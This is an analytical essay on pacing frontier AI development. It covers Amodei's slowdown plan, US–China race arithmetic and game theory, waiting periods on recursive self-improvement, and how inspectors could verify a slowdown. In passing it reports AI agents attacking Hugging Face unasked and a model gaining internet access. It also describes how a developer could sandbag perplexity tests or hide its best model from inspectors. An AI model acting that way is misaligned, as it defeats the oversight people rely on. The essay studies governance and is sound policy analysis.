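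Amodei gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, that July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. He feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

Amodei also thought extra time had become more useful. In 2023, models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, so a slowdown would have given safety researchers little to study. Researchers can learn from current models both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He wrote that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels, alignment research could greatly reduce the danger.

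His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so they can check its safety practices and how it trains its models. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

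As Bauschard (2026) explains in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that the second step is limited because democracies can slow only by the amount of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed more than that, he expects those projects to take the risks that American companies were avoiding and, if they survived, to put China in a position to dominate democracies militarily.

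Amodei would lengthen the US lead over China while slowing AI development. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote use of data centers outside China. China's commerce ministry rejected his essay within days.

### What a nine-month lead could buy

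Suppose, for illustration, that the American lead equals nine months of progress at full speed, and that American developers move half their capacity to safety, which halves their progress. A rival at full speed then closes the gap by half a month of progress every month and catches up in 18 months. By then the Americans have put the equivalent of nine months of their full capacity into safety.

If export controls hold the rival to 80% of full speed, it gains only 0.3 months on the US each month. It then needs 30 months to catch up, and in that time the US puts 15 months' worth of capacity into safety. In general, with a lead of *L* months, an American speed of *r* and a rival speed of *q*, the rival catches up after *L*/(*q* − *r*) months.

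| Share of capacity moved to safety | Rival at full speed: months until it catches up | Capacity spent on safety, in full months | Rival at 80%: months until it catches up | Capacity spent on safety, in full months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | 9 | never | no limit |
| 50% | 18 | 9 | 30 | 15 |
| 100% | 9 | 9 | about 11 | about 11 |

If the rival works at full speed, the Americans get nine months' worth of safety work in total, whatever share of their capacity they move to it. Once controls slow the rival, a modest shift yields more safety work than a complete halt to capabilities work. If the Americans then move only a fifth of their capacity, the rival never catches up.

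The totals also show how much later the Americans reach any given capability than they would have at full speed. A nine-month lead allows a delay of at most nine months, less than Amodei's "extra year or two". With the rival at 80%, moving half of capacity allows 15 months. His timetable therefore depends on holding China back, or on China slowing itself, unless the lead is already longer than most of the evidence suggests.

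The result would change if the rival mainly copied. If Chinese developers could only reproduce what American companies had nine months earlier, they would slow down whenever the Americans did and never overtake them. *America First* raises the possibility that the United States could in that case slow down on its own. If only half the rival's progress comes from copying, the rival drops to three-quarters speed when the Americans drop to half speed, and the nine-month lead lasts 36 months. Measures against distillation should lengthen the lead by taking away a shortcut, but they also make Chinese progress depend less on American progress, so a slowdown in America would do less to slow China.

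If AI doubles the speed of research in both countries, the rival catches up in 9 months instead of 18, or 15 instead of 30. Safety researchers could get as much done in that shorter time if AI doubled their speed too, but it may not, because some safety questions need human judgment or long observation. If progress compounds, a leading country that slows down also gives up part of its future acceleration, so its lead runs out sooner than the table indicates.

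### The speed limit and what companies have done

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, outlined legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control over the overall pace of frontier development. The speed limit is a waiting period. Amodei proposed 60 to 90 days, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*. Anthropic is trying out a shorter version, in which it must wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model to help develop the next one.

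A rule like this causes little delay while each generation takes many months to build, but it becomes more restrictive as the loop speeds up. If every generation had to wait 90 days before helping with the next, a company could complete at most about four a year, however fast its AI worked. Anthropic's version, a 14-day wait, would allow up to 26, so it would hardly restrain a fast recursion. A company could also get around either rule if it can keep improving the older model that is already doing its research.

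杨 reports that Anthropic also delayed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, to improve alignment and protect the model from theft. It is moving more than 100 employees from core development to safety, alignment and monitoring. These are real sacrifices, but much smaller than those in the worked example. Six weeks is about a sixth of a nine-month lead, and 100 people are a small part of a company that has recruited thousands.

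OpenAI has gone further for short periods. On August 18, 2026, it announced a two-week pause of some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported. Then, from September 20 to October 1, it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to its November statement *Managing frontier AI risk*. A leading company can evidently stop its most important work for a week or two during a race and then resume it. But these pauses followed safety problems inside the company and were far too short to show whether it would give up months of its lead.

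### Whether a pause is undesirable or only unlikely

In Part 2, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Six days later, on December 6, he said on social media that he would support a pause if it were global and verifiable. Betz (2026) stresses in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that the pause would have to include China. Amodei called the chances of China joining "very low" but said "we should try", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026).

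In both statements, Amodei considers a pause unlikely, but the two are harder to reconcile on whether a pause would be good. In November he argued against pausing because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. A verified global pause would address only the first of these reasons. By supporting one anyway, he seems to have accepted that extra safety work could be worth delaying the benefits, provided everyone stops. The simplest reading is that in November he meant a pause by the United States or its companies, though he did not limit his words to that.

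He considers a global slowdown more realistic. Democracies would constrain China through export controls and better security, and China would limit its own development because AI threatens the Communist Party's hold on power. Reports differ on which policy he expects to yield an extra year or two. The Express Tribune links the estimate to a global pause, while 정 (2026), in *"美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조*, links it to a package of measures that includes chip controls, action against distillation and tighter laboratory security. A global pause could last as long as both sides kept to it, but the package can yield an extra year or two only if it slows China down.

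### Would slowing hand China the lead?

Leavy (2026) states the usual objection in its title, *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. The objection applies to a long slowdown by America alone, which Amodei also opposes, but it applies less well to a slowdown that ends before the lead runs out. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answered in Part 2 that the United States has other ways to restrain China and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. But the precautions can't take more time than the lead allows, and if Mallaby is right that the race is a dead heat, there is no lead to use. A government that wanted to follow Amodei would need to estimate the lead regularly and have a rule for speeding up again when it shrank.

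Bauschard objects that Amodei never makes clear what the lead is in. China could be ahead in factories and robots while America has the better models, and turning a model into military power takes minerals, factories and trained soldiers. He also sees a contradiction in warning that AI could escape human control while assuming that China's AI would obey the Chinese state. He adds that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing fear it is running out of time to act. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect this fear to lead to sabotage.

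One can answer the first point by defining the lead narrowly, as the time until Chinese systems can do AI research as well as the best American systems do now. This lead matters most if AI speeds up AI research, and outsiders might be able to test for it. But this definition doesn't show that losing the lead would bring military defeat. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing marines from the Second World War. A gap of a few months might matter much less, in which case there would be less reason to fear using up the whole lead.

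### American competitors and the company that sets the pace

For any one American company, the nearest rival is probably American. Suppose Anthropic moved half its capacity to safety while a domestic competitor two months behind continued at full speed. The competitor would catch up in four months, long before China did. Anthropic has made a similar point about a pause by a single laboratory: "It would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Downes 2026, a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*). The lead over China becomes the limit on slowing down only once American companies slow together.

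The leading AI companies have shown some willingness to slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signatures from their employees on a letter about being able to control the pace of frontier AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei's September essay and promised to admit independent evaluators as well (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). But each company would still gain by slowing down a little less than the others.

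Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and for that reason he doesn't want the industry to police itself, especially on terms set by a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a newsletter, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he criticizes Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. He argues that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, while METR, the nonprofit evaluator Amodei named as an example, has no such power. Karpf also observes that Amodei, despite his concern, did not delay the share sale, which went ahead on November 19.

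Part 2 answers some of this criticism, since Amodei now says that voluntary restraint is not enough and asks for laws that would bind every frontier company. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei would also let states go further than federal law and would not let compliance shield a company from liability. Karpf's suspicion of self-interest remains, but it fits export controls, which mainly hurt Anthropic's Chinese competitors, better than it fits a waiting period. A waiting period would most hurt the company whose newest model is the best at AI research, which could well be Anthropic.

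## Whether the United States and China could slow together

If China slowed down too, American companies could spend longer on safety without using up their lead. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that he often hears people in the AI industry dismiss this possibility. They argue that America can't slow down unless China does, and that China won't. Whether they are right depends partly on what each government fears most.

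### Two versions of the race

Suppose each country can either race or slow. If only one races, it gains 10 points from its lead and the other loses 10. Suppose also that the chance of people losing control of AI is zero if both slow, 15% if one races and 20% if both race, and that a loss of control hurts both countries equally. These numbers are only for illustration. The table shows one country's expected score, and the other country faces the same choices.

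| Cost of losing control | Own choice | Rival slows | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | Slow | 0 | −13 |
| 20 points | Race | 7 | −4 |
| 100 points | Slow | 0 | −25 |
| 100 points | Race | −5 | −20 |

If the penalty for losing control is 20 points, a country scores higher by racing, whatever its rival does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both countries race and score −4, although each would score 0 if they slowed together. If the penalty is 100 points, racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, but slowing is the best reply to a rival that slows. An agreement to slow is then stable, because neither country gains by breaking it. Game theorists call this an assurance game. A country should then slow if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to slow. If the penalty is 150 points, that threshold falls to about 17%.

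In this example, mutual slowing is stable only if both governments think losing control would be nearly seven times as bad as losing the race, because a government that races alone raises the risk of losing control by only 15 percentage points. A government that thinks its own racing adds little risk may keep racing even if it fears losing control much more than losing the race.

Mutual slowing can become stable if the two countries expect to gain less from a lead, just as it can if they fear losing control more. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, told Thompson that the prisoner's dilemma is real but that he doubts superintelligence would bring a "decisive strategic advantage". If a lead were worth 2 points instead of 10, mutual slowing would be stable even if the harm from losing control stayed at 20.

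### What Chinese developers are aiming for

In 2024 the Commission had little evidence that China was racing for AGI, but the evidence about Chinese companies is now much better. Thompson cites a leaked transcript of a closed investor meeting in May 2026, which showed that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was devoted to building AGI. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that Luo Fuli, who leads work on Xiaomi's AI model, predicted at a state-backed technology forum in March that "self-evolution" would dominate the coming year in AI.

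*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.ai, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie considers recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI. He also sees new risks for human oversight, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026).

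These companies may not expect what American companies expect; jacquesthibs has the impression that they take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, whom Thompson quotes, finds that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI emerging slowly, through robots and feedback from the physical world, while Americans more often imagine a sudden explosion of intelligence driven by software alone. If Qian is right, a limit on software-driven self-improvement would set China back less than the United States, which might make it easier for Beijing to accept. But Zhipu's plan for a self-training model suggests that at least one Chinese company wants to pursue the software route as well.

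Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow American solutions to alignment and security. Followers would slow somewhat if American companies did. They would also have done less safety work of their own if they ever took the lead.

The Chinese government's aims are harder to determine. Sheehan says that AI is the technology China's leaders care about most, but mainly because it can improve many industries, from manufacturing to scientific research. Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* quotes a Chinese policy text that encourages developers to "explore pathways" toward AGI, alongside work on agents and robots. This official support for AGI falls far short of a national race to build it first.

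### The *Qiushi* article

On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article on the problems of global AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. The writer warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The writer added that no country could manage such risks alone.

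According to jacquesthibs, Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Other readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Readers also disagree about the translation, since some Chinese readers understand the key phrase, 智能爆发, as a looser "intelligence burst". The journal's website reprinted the warning on November 27, so the editors evidently did not consider it a mistake.

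The remedies are much milder than the warning. A companion piece on the *Qiushi* website calls for safety red lines and human control of AI, but also for room for industry to innovate. It proposes that countries start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust before attempting harder ones. Neither piece proposes slowing down. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a commentary on the same website had accepted that loss of control was a real risk, but argued that the answer was faster governance and certainly not a refusal to develop AI.

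Chinese state media have also featured people who favor going slower. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, under the headline "Better slow than sorry". A publication from CISS, Tsinghua University's center for international security, describes talks between American and Chinese experts on loss of control and confidence-building measures. One contributor found that many experts on both sides had similar worries.

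All this suggests that influential people in China believe losing control of AI could be catastrophic, and mutual slowing requires that belief. There is less sign that they think Chinese development adds much to the danger. The July commentary blamed the Hugging Face attack on America's market-led approach and its neglect of safety. A government that takes this view could greatly fear losing control of AI and still see little reason to slow its own companies.

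### Asking for restraint while tightening chip controls

In his September essay, Amodei asked democracies to try to coordinate with authoritarian states, and also to deny China advanced chips. Stan reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as more evidence of an American bid for "technological hegemony in AI". The state-run Global Times gathered three Chinese researchers to argue that Amodei wanted both cooperation and containment. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, said Amodei admits that pacing would eventually need China's help but is openly trying to widen the American lead.

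This is a serious objection, because an agreement to slow would be worth less to China if it preserved an American lead. In the table, both countries score 0 when both slow, which assumes that neither is behind. Suppose instead that China loses 6 points by staying behind. With the penalty for losing control set at 100 points, China would then get −6 from mutual slowing and −5 from racing while America slowed, so it would break the agreement. Tighter controls could therefore turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma for China. The *Qiushi* article also blames repeated rounds of export controls for destroying trust, and lists joint risk assessment among the kinds of cooperation that have suffered.

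But rivals have combined containment with agreements before. The United States restricted technology exports to the Soviet Union throughout the Cold War, and the two countries still agreed to limit their missiles in 1972. The United States could also offer to relax its chip controls in return for limits on automated research that it could verify, so that China would gain by slowing. China would have very little reason to agree if the United States demanded restraint while promising to keep it behind indefinitely.

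### What the two governments have agreed

In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson saw "little sign of an AI arms control agreement" between the United States and China, and thought that only money and physical limits constrained the race (Ferguson 2026). Talks have advanced since then but have not reached limits on AI development.

On September 26, the United States and China agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, with the next session in November, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). Axios reported that the United States had also announced a channel for AI incidents. Such a channel could stop one government from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it only commits the two countries to communicate and doesn't limit how much AI research their companies automate.

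Three days later, President Trump and the heads of six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
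- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the other three

China is not a party to the accord, which is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". It does not limit how much research AI may do or how fast a company may advance. The monitoring could still matter for automated research because it covers training as well as finished products. An auditor might notice that people had stopped reviewing the work of research agents, but the company would decide what to do about it. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) notes that the text leaves room for future laws, and that Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

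The accord did not lead to joint safety work. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported on October 2 that Trump had turned down proposals for it despite the progress at his summit with Xi Jinping.

Trump's tone had changed by November 20, the day after he met Xi in Shenzhen. He said he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to jacquesthibs, but did not say what these would be. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. In its short record of the meeting, Beijing said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported.

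Nothing announced so far limits automated AI research in either country. A promise to keep AI under human control might eventually support such a limit, because fully automated research would leave people with little control over how the next model turned out. But each government could say that it already keeps the promise.

### What inspectors would have to detect

A July 2026 proposal covered in Axios' *First look* (2026) calls for a "verified slowdown", in which companies in several countries would approach superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a year. How hard the slowdown would be to verify depends on which activity the agreement limits.

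Large training runs are the easiest to find, since satellites and power records can reveal the data centers they need. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) describes a way to check what a data center's chips are doing. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of how it trained that model. Inspectors could then repeat parts of the training and see whether the results matched the snapshots. They would also track chip sales, so that a developer couldn't train the model on undeclared chips.

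Shifting existing chips from safety to capabilities research leaves far fewer traces than buying chips or building data centers. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and has promised to use 20,000 of them for safety research. If it secretly uses those 20,000 to improve its next model instead, its electricity use may hardly change. Even an inspector who could read the code might struggle to classify the work, because some methods, such as those that make a model follow instructions more reliably, are useful for both safety and performance. A promise to reserve a share of computing for safety would therefore be one of the hardest to check.

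A waiting period like the one Amodei proposes falls somewhere in between. Inspectors would need to know when a company finished training a model and when that model began helping to develop its successor. Both dates should appear in the company's internal records, but outsiders couldn't determine them from satellite photographs.

Inspectors need to catch only serious violations, but they must do so before the violator gains much. Suppose both countries agree to work at half speed and one secretly returns to full speed. It gains half a month of progress for every month it goes undetected, so an inspection every three months would limit its gain to about six weeks. But if it secretly starts a recursion that runs at ten times normal speed, it gains nine and a half months of progress each month, or more than two years between inspections. This is a strong reason to set up verification before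 research is fully automated, while inspectors still have time to correct their mistakes.

Detecting cheating quickly also helps if the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer to race even if it knew its rival was slowing, so trust alone would not make them slow down. But if the rival would soon find out and start racing too, the advantage from cheating would be brief, and keeping the agreement could be worth more. Threats of sabotage might further deter cheating, but they also risk escalation.

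### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators embedded at AI companies could see much of what satellites can't. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* says the company can require narrow redactions in the evaluators' reports but can't veto the reports. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations, including METR and Apollo Research, another AI safety evaluator. Each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Evaluators with such access could check how a company divides its computing power if their agreements allowed it.

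An international version would be much harder to arrange. Washington would hesitate to let Chinese inspectors into Anthropic, where they might learn how to copy its models, and Beijing would have the same worry about Americans at DeepSeek. The two governments could instead use inspectors from other countries, or let each country's own evaluators answer a short list of questions under rules that both sides had approved. Inspectors might report only whether a company had kept to its waiting period, for example, and nothing about the model's design. Each side would still need a way to check that the evaluators were independent, since a domestic evaluator might find it hard to accuse its own government of cheating.

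The American arrangements are a useful trial of the method, but the companies involved chose to take part. In their open letter, employees of the leading laboratories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development. Their request suggests that those tools are not ready.

### Measuring the model instead of the work

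An agreement could limit how capable models may be instead of classifying the research that produces them. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web reported that they suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, an idea from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

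To calculate perplexity, a tester gives the model a passage and records the probability the model assigns to each word, or piece of a word, that comes next. If those probabilities are *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*). A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and a better predictor has a lower score. Perplexity would be useful in a treaty because inspectors could run the same test on any language model and compare its score with the agreed limit, without judging what each research team was doing.

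Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning.

His last objection is especially damaging to a limit on automated research. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at planning experiments and fixing its own mistakes without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay under the perplexity limit while training a better AI researcher, the capability an agreement would most need to restrain. Gaming the limit is also a bigger problem between rival countries than between companies that have evaluators on site. A developer could train a model to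 do badly on the kind of text inspectors use, or show them a weaker model and hide its best one. Perplexity might work as one of several measures, combined with tests of research ability and inspectors who can confirm which model they are testing.

### Making the race safer without slowing it

Some people conclude that nobody can slow the race, and that governments should try to make it safer instead. In practice, both governments' official positions are close to this. The White House accord lets companies continue at full speed with more internal controls, and the *Qiushi* pieces combine red lines with room for innovation. The two governments could do a lot on this basis, such as warning each other about escaped agents, sharing methods for containing models, and keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons.

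Much of this needs little verification, because each country benefits when the other's systems stay under control. An American company that finds a better way to detect deception in AI loses little by sharing it with Zhipu, unless the method also makes models more capable. Chorzempa's account suggests that Chinese laboratories would welcome the help.

But shared safety work can also give each country a reason to break an agreement to slow, as the table helps to explain. Suppose that losing control subtracts 100 points and that shared safety work halves the risk, to 7.5% if one country races and 10% if both do. The score when both race improves from −20 to −10. But racing against a rival that slows scores 2.5 instead of −5, so each country would rather race than keep the agreement. If both race, they are better off than in the original race but worse off than if they had slowed together.

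Safety work also has to keep up with research that AI is accelerating. The *Qiushi* article acknowledges that countries often take years to negotiate a single technical standard. Starting with climate warnings and disaster relief may be a sensible way to build trust, but Amodei thinks dangerous swarms of agents could be 6 to 12 months away. If he is roughly right, the two governments would have to discuss automated research long before cooperation on easier subjects had built much trust.
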